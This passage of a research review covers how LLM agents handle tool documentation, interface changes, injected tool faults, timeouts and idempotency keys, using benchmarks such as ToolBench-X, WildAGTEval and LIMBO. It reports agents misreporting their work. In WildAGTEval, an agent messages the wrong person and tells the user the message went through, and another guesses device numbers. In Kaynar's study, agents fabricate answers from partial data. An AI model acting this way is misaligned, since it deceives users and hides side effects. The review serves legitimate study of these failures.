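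Huang compared several approaches on SPRING-5, with luna as the agent, and measured the share of avoidable calls that the new documentation eliminated. At 100%, the agent would need only the ideal number of calls. Huang reimplemented EasyTool and DRAFT for the comparison, and these versions may perform differently from the originals.

| Method | What the rewriting model sees | Avoidable cost removed | 95% interval |
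|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The existing definition | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
| Gradual rewriting | One agent transcript per review | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| Single rewrite | All practice transcripts | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| Repeated rewriting with answers | All practice transcripts, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

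EasyTool's result is unsurprising because a model can't restore a rule that is missing from its input. In another run, a single rewrite based on 20 transcripts removed 14.2% of the avoidable cost, and one based on 172 removed 34.0%. Knowing which answers were right seems to have helped further. Hand-written descriptions removed about 98%, so a developer who knows the rule should document it.

DocsChisel needs known answers, which limits where it can help. The shop could prepare test orders, each with the correct refund, but whoever prepared them would need to know whether the tool counts in cents, and could then fix the description directly. The method makes most sense for a large collection of tools, where checking outcomes is easier than finding which sentence in a description causes the errors.

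### What developers should write

The same field can help one model and hurt another, so no template will suit every agent. Hasan and colleagues advise developers to start with a tool's purpose and guidelines for its use, and to add other parts only where tests justify the extra length. Leaving out examples made no statistically significant difference in the five model and domain combinations they checked. They also recommend that developers review generated text before publishing it.

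The most valuable facts to add are those a reader could not guess, and these are often found only in the code. Huang cites a 2020 study by Zhong and colleagues of nine software libraries, in which 86.2% of the parameters with usage rules had those rules only in the code. Developers should also make sure that types and descriptions agree, and test each new description alongside the neighbouring tools.

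For the shop's refund tool, this advice might lead to the following definition:

```
issue_refund    "Refund all or part of a paid order. Moves real money
                 and emails the customer. The original payment must have
                 cleared. After a timeout, call get_refunds before
                 trying again."
    order_id        text, required             "Starts with #, as in #4821"
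    amount_cents    whole number, required     "4000 means $40"
```

An agent builder who doesn't control the server can still improve its tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces the descriptions before the model reads them, without changing the server's code. The builder then has to update the replacement when the tool changes.

### When the interface changes

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested what happens when a tool's definition changes but the tool still does the same job. Their results, reported in October 2026, cover three kinds of change: renamed parameters, examples that use the old names, and distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the right tool's. They invented the changes but checked them against 11 entries in the official change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six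 entries matched directly and three were close.

Distractors caused most of the loss in accuracy. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and one of the two benchmarks was a set of 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the details of a request are spread over a conversation. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Outdated examples lowered it by 1.3 points and renamed parameters by 0.7, differences small enough to be due to chance.

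Overlap between tools probably matters more than their number. In Huang's tests, agents did about as well with ten tools as with one, because most of the tools did clearly different things. For a shop's agent, adding a `cancel_order` tool alongside `issue_refund` may therefore cause more trouble than adding a weather forecast tool.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program that checks each call against the current definitions for a known tool name, all the required arguments and the right structure. If the call fails, the model receives a list of the errors and the tool's current definition, and gets one chance to repair the call. If the call has no tool name, the model first has to choose from the available tools.

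| Method, with Qwen3.5-9B | DICE-BENCH (300 tasks) | BFCL (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| *Main runs* | | |
| After the changes, no remedy | 0.717 | 0.580 |
| Check and one repair attempt | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| *Separate runs* | | |
| After the changes, no remedy | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Plain retry | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Retry with a list of tool names | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| Check and one repair attempt | 0.813 | 0.795 |

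Plain retry barely helped because it gave the model the same input again, at a setting that makes the output nearly repeatable. The error list gave the model new information. The repair step also fixed some mistakes that the model had made before the interface changed. These account for 10 of the 29 improvements on DICE-BENCH and 12 of the 45 on BFCL. The repair step didn't break any correct calls on either benchmark.

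The benefit varied with the model. On BFCL, repair raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3.5-35B from 0.635 to 0.845 but that of Llama-4-Scout only from 0.635 to 0.665, mostly because Llama often failed to name a tool. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840, and repair raised it to 0.860, a gain that could be chance. The study did not include any of the strongest models of 2026, which may need repair even less for changes of this kind.

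A harness can run such a check before it sends the call, so a repair can't cause a second refund. Repairs add some delay. In a timed run on BFCL, 27% of calls needed a repair, which took 13 seconds on average.

The check can't catch a call that is valid but wrong, because the schema describes only which calls the tool accepts. An amount in the wrong unit passes, and so does an order number with two digits swapped. To detect either mistake, the program would need other information, such as the customer's message or the price of the kettle. Tighter schemas help a little, for instance by setting a maximum refund, but many wrong values will still pass.

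How often the check misses a failure depends on the change. After the interface changed, Qwen3.5-9B failed 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 45 BFCL tasks that it had solved before, and the check missed only two of these 67 failures. Among all the tasks the model failed after the change, including those it had not solved before, the check missed 22 of 85 on DICE-BENCH and 11 of 84 on BFCL. Renaming a parameter is a favourable case for the check because it tends to produce calls that break the schema, whereas a switch to cents would produce no schema errors.

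### Learning a tool by trying it

A strong model arguably doesn't need good documentation, because it can try a tool and see what happens. *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024) describes a method in which a model experiments with each new API within a fixed budget and records what worked. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) presents ToolMaster, which trains models to try out their tools before they begin a task.

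*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which an agent attempts a task, and a second model reads the transcript and updates the tool descriptions for the next attempt. The first test used simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, with meaningless names and no descriptions. GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.80 after three or four rounds on average, without seeing the correct answers. In another version, the functions had descriptions but no information about their parameters. Its accuracy began at zero, because it kept calling the functions without arguments, and rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with full documentation.

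It learned much less about tools whose quality becomes clear only after many calls. In one test, the agent played chess by choosing each turn among four programs that specialised in different phases of the game. GPT-5 picked the best program 23.5% of the time before practice, 40.1% after practice, and 64.4% with accurate descriptions. When the programs differed only in overall strength, the figures were 24.9%, 29.1%, and 100%. Here the second model did have information about the agent's performance during practice.

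Newer models are probably better at this, but an agent learns nothing from a trial if the result is wrong but looks right. The agents in SPRING-5 could make up to 25 calls per task, so they could experiment. Yet 54% of luna's wrong answers and 50% of sol's came without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry, so nothing in those sessions would have prompted the agent to investigate. Error messages also make a difference. Two of Huang's tools differed only in whether the error message for a rejected call included a way forward, and luna's costs on them were 11.6 and 25.0 times the ideal.

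The strongest results for learning by trial also come from settings where mistakes are harmless, such as calculating the area of a polygon. A trial refund in the live shop, however, may send a customer $4,000. Trying a tool is reasonable if it only reads data, the developer provides a test environment, or someone can fully undo the effect. The agent shouldn't decide this from the tool's name or hints alone.

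The agent also needs a way to check the result. In a test copy of the shop, it could refund 40 on a dummy order, look up the payment and see that 40 cents had moved. If the agent saw only "Refund accepted", the trial would seem to confirm the wrong unit. Someone then has to record the result for later runs and repeat the trial when the service changes.

An agent that relies on a trial, even a careful one, assumes that the tool will behave the same way next time. If a practice refund fails because the payment system is overloaded, the agent may record a refund limit that does not exist.

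## Experiments that make tools misbehave

A live service fails at unpredictable moments, so an agent may do better in one trial than in the next because it met fewer faults. Fault injection lets researchers control when faults occur. They place a program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged, but at chosen points it returns an error or alters the result. Researchers can then run the same task with and without the fault.

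### What makes such a test fair

In the shop, the program might let the order lookup through, return a timeout for the first call to `issue_refund`, and let the second call through. The test designer decides which call fails, what the agent sees, and whether retrying helps.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, point out that random faults can reward a poor strategy. If a fault happens to vanish on the next call, an agent that retries everything looks robust, while an agent that makes a sensible choice may fail because its fault persisted. They therefore fix the situation in advance. Either a retry can work, or the agent has to switch to another tool that offers the same information, or nothing works and the agent should hand the task to a person. (In their simulation, a call that returns an error never takes effect, so a retry is always safe. Real services don't guarantee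 this.)

Most benchmarks use only tasks that can be solved, because otherwise a low score could just mean that the tasks were impossible. Sigdel and Baral (2026) built *ToolMisuseBench*, a set of 6,800 tasks with faults that anyone can replay exactly. They tested three simple rule-based programs, and no language model, on 1,000 of the tasks. All three succeeded on 25% of them, and none succeeded when the fault concerned permissions or rate limits (caps on the number of requests). These scores don't show whether the unsolved tasks can be solved.

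A sensible agent may miss an answer that it could have reached. In Kraishan's October experiment, each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally. One fault was a message that a tool was no longer available, so an agent that believed the message could do worse than one that ignored it and called again. This was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery. Agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 39.9% of these trials, but two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the fault does not explain all of the failures.

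### Five kinds of fault in ToolBench-X

ToolBench-X, which Tian and colleagues published in June 2026, has 1,106 tasks on everyday subjects such as orders, bills and appointments. A model wrote each task and its working tools, usually four, and then added one kind of fault to the task. The researchers automatically ran the intended recovery route to confirm that it still led to the original answer, and five reviewers checked the tasks by hand.

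| Fault | Example | Mean success, twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The documentation promises dollars, but the tool returns cents | 0.423 |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops the date from a valid request | 0.260 |
| Execution failure | The service receives a valid call and times out | 0.326 |
| Output drift | The tool returns the right number with a unit attached, inside another field | 0.581 |
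| Cross-source conflict | Two merchants' coupon lists disagree, or one is incomplete | 0.319 |

The best of the twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 0.513. GPT-5.4 scored 0.453, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.425 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.410, while Kimi-K2.6 came last with 0.212. To measure how much the faults lowered scores, the researchers tested five models, not all of them among the twelve, on a sample of 200 tasks with and without faults. The models scored 35 to 50 points higher with working tools, so the faults caused most of the failures.

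The differences between fault types are less certain. Each task received only a fault that suited it, so the fault types were tested on different tasks, some of which may have been harder to begin with. The rules were also strict. An agent had ten rounds per task, with one action per round, and could retry a failed tool only once unless it had a hint. A production harness might allow more retries, which would help with timeouts in particular.

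### What agents do after an error

After the first failed call, agents in ToolBench-X most often tried the same tool again (44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model). Fewer than 12% of runs stopped after that failure. The prompt partly explains this, since it told agents to retry a failed tool or use another one.

Frequent retrying did not separate the good models from the poor ones. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o both retried often but scored 0.513 and 0.359, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched tools more often and scored in the middle. Retrying can resolve a temporary timeout but not an error caused by a renamed field.

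Tian and colleagues also sorted the 8,130 failed runs by what the agent did. In 48.6% of them it kept calling tools without making progress, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The proportions varied a lot between models. Qwen-3.0-30B kept calling tools without progress in 79% of its failed runs, whereas Doubao stopped early or gave an invalid answer in 58% of its failed runs.

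Agents behave differently when a tool call fails without a visible error. Kaynar and colleagues injected faults into real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with four models. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. When a call failed visibly and the agent retried it three or more times, only 7.0% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. Few of these runs solved the task, because the faults were permanent, but 82.2% ended without the agent asserting a wrong answer.

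### Diagnosis or recovery?

An agent may fail when a tool is faulty because it hasn't identified the fault, or because it has but can't find a way around it. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by having agents retry the tasks they had failed in the sample of 200. In one condition, the agent got a short hint describing what was wrong with the tools. In another, it got ten extra rounds and a record of its failed attempt, but no hint.

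The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 0.840 with hints and 0.520 with extra rounds. Both conditions offer another attempt, so the researchers attribute the difference to the information in the hint, which describes the fault without giving the answer. An agent that knows the fault can therefore usually recover, and diagnosis is the main bottleneck.

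This argument's weak step is assuming that a hint contains only a diagnosis. The instructions for writing hints allow information "to support recovery" and rule out only the final answer. Another prompt tells agents to reuse values exactly "unless a hint explicitly requires normalization", which suggests that some hints state what to do. For certain faults, the diagnosis can't be separated from the fix, since telling an agent that the tool now returns cents also tells it to divide by 100.

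The comparison with extra rounds may also be unfair. The prompts suggest that agents there could still retry each failed tool only once. If so, they couldn't use the extra rounds for the repeated attempts that a temporary fault sometimes needs. A cleaner test would give the agent only the name of the fault type. The agent's prompt has a place for this label, but the paper's comparison has no run with the label alone.

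Chen and colleagues provide evidence that recovering from a tool failure is a separate problem from detecting it, at least for a small model. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of alternative tools, rules on when to retry, switch or stop, and past recovery rates for each tool and error. On tasks with timeouts, its success rate rose from 12.4% to 32.5%, even though the model could already see from the error message that the request had timed out. Gains were similar for rate limits, server errors and malformed responses. When the tool returned plausible wrong values, the same advice lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, perhaps because the agent did not know it needed the advice.

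Kraishan's experiment measured noticing faults and recovering from them separately, and it also suggests that one does not guarantee the other. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions of the same models, but changed their plan 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally well. Telling the models to check each tool result did not improve detection.

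ToolBench-X therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a brief explanation of the fault helps much more than extra attempts. It matters little to a tool's developer whether the explanation helps by diagnosing the fault or by suggesting a remedy, since an error message can do both. But someone has to write the explanation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports an October survey of programs that run models or route requests to them, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, and none of them added an explanation to a failed tool result.

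### Damage at different points of a single call

ToolBench-X tests whole tasks, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zheng, Wu and Chang (August 2026) tested one call at a time in *ToolRobustBench*, which uses 16 simulated tools for jobs such as planning a route or creating a support ticket. They changed one part of the process in each test, at three levels of severity, and collected 15,456 results from seven models.

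| What changed | Example | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | An internal code replaces the name `get_weather` | 0.918 |
| The user's request | The user adds a condition that contradicts an earlier one | 0.773 |
| Execution and status messages | The service times out after sending part of the result | 0.688 |
| The returned result | Fields are missing, or an old value stands in for the current one | 0.455 |

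The models succeeded in 97.9% of cases with nothing changed, 86.9% under light changes, 72.4% under medium changes and 49.1% under heavy changes. Every model did worst on damaged results, where even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the seven, scored only 0.568.

Problems with names were fairly easy to fix. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 21 of 30 tasks with changed interfaces, and in all 30 once the researchers put a plain name next to each obscure one. Two problems at once were often worse than either alone. In five selected combinations, mean success under heavy changes was 0.200, compared with 0.292 for the more harmful change in each pair by itself.

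### Results that nobody could repair

The lowest score for any kind of damage was 0.142, when the researchers deleted fields from the results or cut off the end. However, this damage may have removed the answer itself.

Zheng and colleagues checked in two ways whether the cases could still be solved with damaged results. They counted the cases that at least one of the seven models solved, and an annotator judged whether the correct answer could still be recovered from the damaged result, fully or in part.

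| Severity | Solved by at least one model | Judged recoverable, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 | 20 of 20 |
| Medium | 25 of 48 | 14 of 20 |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 | 7 of 20 |
| All | 49 of 144 (34.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

The objection is largely right for heavy damage. The annotator considered 13 of the 20 results beyond repair, so a model's failure on such a case reveals little about its ability. The objection is much weaker for light damage, because all 20 results looked at least partly recoverable, yet no model solved 25 of the 48 cases.

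The paper's comparison of 68.3% for the human with 27.8% for the best model exaggerates the gap, because partial recovery counts only for the human. The annotator also only had to judge that an answer was recoverable, while the model had to produce it.

The main finding holds without these cases, which make up a quarter of the tests with damaged results. Leaving them out raises the mean for that category from 0.455 to about 0.56, still far below the 0.918 for changed interfaces.

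A more serious problem is that the benchmark gives the same score to an agent that reports a missing field and one that invents its contents, because a run counts as a success only if the final result matches the expected one. If the amount is missing from one of the shop's order records, an agent that says so causes a delay, while one that guesses pays out the wrong sum.

Kaynar and colleagues graded fabricated answers and honest failures separately. When a tool returned partial data, 39.5% of runs ended with the correct answer, 38.3% with a fabricated one and 22.2% with an honest failure, a category that also includes runs with no answer. More than a third of the unsuccessful runs were not fabrications. When the operating system denied access to a file, honest failures rose to 78.1% and fabrications fell to 15.3%. The outcome seems to depend heavily on what the tool returns. In a further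 test, the researchers kept the fault at the same point but replaced the partial data with a valid, empty result. Correct answers rose from 42.0% to 55.6%.

Few benchmarks reward an agent for stopping at the right moment. Chen and colleagues included impossible tasks in their agent's training but left them out of the evaluation, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for handing over an impossible task.

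### Eight complications of ordinary APIs

Tools can also cause trouble without breaking. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (January 2026) describes WildAGTEval, a benchmark with 86 working functions for shopping, messaging, smart-home devices and similar uses. It covers eight complications that the researchers consider common in real APIs. They tested ten models on 50 conversations. The newest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025).

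| Complication | Example | Result without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual format rules | An order number needs the carrier's code in front, as in "UPS-345" | 66.3%, 58.5% |
| Similar functions | `search_product` and `search_inventory` do different jobs | 48.0%, 43.4% |
| Required order of calls | A lamp has to be on before its colour can change | Not tested separately |
| Ambiguous descriptions | A temperature setting has no unit | Not tested separately |
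| Notices in results | A success message also recommends another function | 75.3%, 73.4% |
| Irrelevant content | Sponsored recipes appear among the search results | 59.8%, 47.0% |
| Feature limits | The service returns only recent messages for now | 2.77 out of 5 |
| System failures | The service returns a cryptic database error | 3.72 out of 5 |

Each percentage is the share of turns in which the agent made the calls needed to fulfil the request. For the two kinds of error, another model graded how well seven of the agents responded.

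Among the four complications measured by accuracy, irrelevant content did the most harm. It lowered accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, or 21% of the starting score. The paper reports the loss as 27.3%, which matches the result of dividing the drop by the final score instead.

In one example, a user asks for recipes that take under 20 minutes. The agent correctly leaves out the sponsored entries and presents a numbered list. When the user asks for details of the fifth and seventh recipes, the agent goes back to the unfiltered data and fetches two sponsored ones instead.

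Clear documentation did not always prevent mistakes. The instructions stated that a light must be on before the agent sets its colour, but Claude Sonnet 4 skipped that step in over 30% of the conversations that required it.

In the most worrying examples, agents change the request so that they can report success. In one, a user asks the agent to text the last person who sent a message. The message history returns an error, with a note that retrieval is limited to recent history, so a request for fewer messages would probably work. Instead, the agent messages the first person in the contact list and tells the user that the message went through. In another, the agent can't retrieve the list of the user's devices, so it guesses device numbers and tries to play a film on them.

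The paper describes this behaviour as occasional but gives no rate, so the examples show only that it happens. The message to the wrong person is also a lasting side effect, and the agent's report conceals it.

### Do changed interfaces or bad results hurt more?

The benchmarks seem to contradict each other on this point.

| Benchmark | Interface problem | Success | Problem with the result | Success |
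|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRobustBench | New names and descriptions, which the agent can read | 0.918 | Missing, false, competing or rearranged content | 0.455 |
| ToolBench-X | Documentation that no longer matches the tool | 0.423 | The right value in a different format | 0.581 |
| WildAGTEval | Unusual but documented format rules | 58.5% (from 66.3%) | Irrelevant content mixed in | 47.0% (from 59.8%) |
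| Bench2Robust (Qwen3-4B) | The tool rejects the call because a field has changed | 14.9% | Plausible wrong values | 33.8% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two benchmarks use the same words differently. In ToolBench-X, a faulty output still contains the right value. ToolRobustBench has a comparable group of tests, which rename or rearrange fields, and mean success on those was 0.460, not very far from the 0.581 in ToolBench-X. ToolRobustBench's overall average for damaged results is lower mainly because other tests remove information.

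The two differ more over interfaces. In ToolRobustBench, the agent reads the new name and description before it calls the tool, so its information is accurate, though obscure. In ToolBench-X, the documentation is out of date, and the agent can discover this only from an error or an odd result. The experiments on interface drift in the previous section fit this explanation, since renaming parameters lowered scores by less than one point when the agent had the current definition. For the shop, renaming `amount` is probably a small problem if the harness reloads the tool's definition, and a large one if it keeps using an old copy.

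Unusually, explicit errors did more damage than silently wrong results in Bench2Robust. Qwen3-4B's success rate was between 6.2% and 15.2% for the six kinds of explicit error, and between 20.6% and 33.8% for the three kinds of silent fault. This is probably because an explicit error in this simulation stops the call from taking effect, so the task stays unfinished unless the agent tries again. With a silent fault, the call goes through and only the reported result is wrong. If the benchmark mainly checks the final records, an agent can pass even if it read a false result. Kraishan reports the opposite ranking for ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks offer several routes to the answer, where silent faults reduced recovery the most.

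Bench2Robust's severe test conditions also limit how far its results apply to working systems. About 40% of calls were at risk of a fault, up to five per task, which the researchers describe as a stress test and not an estimate of real failure rates. Seven models did worse in 69 of 70 comparisons under these conditions, by up to 46.7 points. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 53.2% of a set of retail tasks when 5% of calls were at risk, compared with 21.6% when about 40% were.

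### Reasoning and newer models

A model's general ability poorly predicts how well it handles faults. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds disturbances to user requests and tool results in existing benchmarks, found no strong correlation between reasoning ability and robustness. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly at similar rates (67.6% and 62.9% of runs), but Haiku fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%.

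Extended reasoning helps in some tests. It raised Qwen-3.5-35B's score on ToolBench-X from 0.372 to 0.419, and Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication increased by 8.3 points when they removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Kraishan, however, found that reasoning models notice fewer faults, although these studies compared different models and different kinds of reasoning.

The newest models may already handle simpler faults well. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in November on an isolated copy of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The main experiment compared advice on how to recover from tool errors with a neutral reminder. The advice changed success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points in three comparisons, but the last two are inconclusive because some results are missing. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, but it could not improve the results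 of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude, which already completed the cases that allowed recovery.

Those tasks were simple in that the prompt supplied the text the agent had to write, so they are weak evidence about how agents handle partial data that looks complete. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4 had the best recovery rate but still fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with such data.

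## Experiments on timeouts and repeated actions

When the shop's agent calls `issue_refund` and gets a timeout, it can't tell whether the service never received the request, issued the refund but failed to deliver the reply, or still has the request queued and will issue the refund in a few minutes. Retrying therefore risks the double refund described in the first section, and stopping may leave the customer without a refund.

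After a timeout, an agent can call `get_refunds` before retrying, as the improved description of `issue_refund` in the section on documentation advised. This works if only the reply was lost, since the refund will be on record. But if the first request is still on its way, `get_refunds` returns nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both refunds go through.

### Why checking cannot guarantee a single refund

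Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no strategy based only on such checks can rule this out. The proof compares two situations in which the tool has no idempotency key and the refund request times out.

1. In the first situation, the request never takes effect. Suppose the agent's strategy always gets the refund done within some time $T$ after the timeout. The only way to do that is to send a second request, so the agent must send one within that time.
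2. In the second situation, the service carries out the original request after a delay $\delta$. Until then, every check gives the same answer as in the first situation, namely that there is no refund.
3. Let $\delta$ be longer than $T$. When the time comes to send the second request, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both situations, so it sends the request in both.
4. The service then carries out the original request as well, and the customer gets two refunds.

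However long an agent waits, a longer delay can still make it fail. An agent that always finishes within an hour will duplicate a refund that goes through after two hours. Li also allows for read-backs that lag behind the service, but this doesn't change the argument.

The agent can get around the proof's assumptions by handing the case to a person instead of guaranteeing that the work gets done. It can also wait if the service promises that no request takes effect after, say, five minutes, but Li notes that few APIs document such a limit. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that a status check would also justify a retry if it could establish that the first request has ended without effect and cannot take effect later, but an empty list of refunds doesn't establish this.

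### What a key requires of the service

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know whether the first call went through. It sends the same key, such as `refund-4821-kettle`, with the first call and every repeat. The service acts on each key at most once, so repeating the call can't move the money twice. The agent repeats the call until it gets a confirmation, so the money moves at least once. Li's proof that keys are sufficient is essentially this argument.

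*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a proposed web standard that was still a draft in October, lists the service's main duties beyond accepting the extra field. If a repeat arrives while the first request is still running, the service should return a conflict error and not start a second refund. It should reject a key reused with a different amount. It also has to publish its rules, including when keys expire, because a client can't otherwise assume that the service will act on a key at all.

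A key prevents repeated actions only while the service stores it. The payment company Stripe promises in its guide *Advanced error handling* to keep keys for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API. After that, a repeat with the old key may start a new payment. Stripe therefore tells programmers to stop retrying after 24 hours and use other means to find out what happened.

Real services may also violate the proof's other assumption, that repeating the call eventually brings a confirmation. If a Stripe request with a key ends in a general server error (HTTP status 500), Stripe stores that error and returns it for every repeat with the same key. The key still prevents a second payment, but the agent or a person has to check whether the first one went through.

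An agent can send an idempotency key only if its tool accepts one. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list a standard idempotency key among its changes. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the harness has to resend the call as a new request with a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but it may already have issued a refund by then. A developer who wants protection against repeated actions has to add the key as an ordinary tool argument.

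Standards for shopping agents are closer to providing this. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which covers checkouts by agents, includes an idempotency key but lists it as optional. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* has merchants test that repeated calls with the same key return the same result.

### The LIMBO experiment

Li built LIMBO to test how agents handle timeouts. It is a sandbox of six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployment. The tasks include charging several customers for an invoice and announcing a new release on two platforms. Eleven kinds of write are unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accept an idempotency key, which lets the service recognize a repeated request. Agents can also read the data back to check whether a write succeeded, but some of these checks lag by two or three minutes, and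 one social platform doesn't offer them.

The sandbox injects one of twelve faults at a chosen write. Afterwards, a program compares everything the services did with what the task required. A duplicate charge still counts as an error if the agent later refunds it. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models from around September 2026. The table shows four of the faults.

| What the service did | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six strongest models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
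|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Acted, but returned an error | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Acted 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Acted twice on one request | Success | 74% | 75% and 75% |

The six strongest models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker ones were MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

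Lost replies caused almost no errors for the strongest models because they nearly always checked whether a write had gone through before repeating it. They also retried when they needed to. When the service had never acted on the first request, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and duplicated something in 0.6%.

The same habit led to duplicate actions when the original request was delayed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and posted it again. It then listed the posts once more, finished the other steps and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared after that, 90 seconds after the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, asked the on-call operator for help, and the announcement appeared only once. Of the six models, Astra had the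 lowest duplicate rate for late requests, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 72%. A better model can therefore reduce the problem, mainly by not acting on an inconclusive check.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to investigate. All eight models had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75% in this case. The rate mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes were unsafe to repeat and had no key, so it would change with a different mix of tools.

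Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicate rates came from the model and how much from the tool contract. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the contract for 30%. For late requests and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Given the gap between Astra and Grok, combining these two faults probably understates the model's share for late requests.

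These percentages don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use, because Li chose where and when the faults occurred. If one refund request in 10,000 timed out and then went through late, an agent that duplicates 56% of such requests would pay twice about once in 18,000 refunds. LIMBO can't provide the real rate, which depends on how often the shop's payment service behaves this way. Li's services follow documented conventions of real ones, but they are simulations.

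The agents were also more careful than they might otherwise have been, because every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed this instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. On the resolvable faults, duplicates rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

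Documentation also made some difference. Removing the statements about how long each read-back lags raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% on a matched set of runs. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent didn't help (24%). The agents seem to have known already that repeating a post creates a second one, but they had no way to tell whether the first was still going to appear.

### Tools that offer no way to check

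In LIMBO, among tools whose writes lacked an idempotency key, those that gave agents no way to check a write were the safest, although one would expect them to be the most dangerous. When a write took effect despite an error or timeout, the strongest models duplicated it in 13% of runs if they had no way to check, 28% if they could query an up-to-date record, and 31% if the record lagged.

The reason is that agents with no read-back asked the operator for help in 87% of their runs. Agents with a read-back used it instead and trusted its result, even though it couldn't show requests still in progress.

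However, the simulated operator is unusually helpful. It answers after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has gone through, and it always knows what happened to the failed write. A real shop's support desk may have to check the same lagging record as the agent. When Li ran a separate test in which the operator never answered, the duplicate rate across all tools hardly changed (26%, compared with 28%). That result doesn't separate out the platform without a read-back, where a low duplicate rate could mean that some posts never went out. The comparison also rests on a single simulated platform, so it is weak support for removing read-backs from real tools.

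A lagging record can cause duplicate writes even when the first write has taken effect. Among runs in which the reply was lost and the agent checked the record before any retry, 13.4% ended with a duplicate if the record lagged, compared with 0.8% if it was up to date.

### How long to wait

Agents misjudged how long to wait before checking whether a late request had gone through. In LIMBO, agents waited at least a minute before repeating a late request in 123 runs, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved a record that was slow to update. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the agent sends the request and then takes up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, it may not be visible for three and a half minutes. The agents waited for the documented lag, counting from the error message, so they checked too soon.

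Li then had the harness do the waiting. When the agent tried to repeat a write whose outcome was unknown, the harness held the call until a set time plus the documented lag had passed since the original request. It then checked the record and sent the call only if the original write was not there. The test used four models and two kinds of delay, one fixed at 90 seconds and one varying between 40 seconds and two hours. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without a duplicate write.

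| Policy | Success, fixed delay | Success, varying delay | Average time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Harness waits 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
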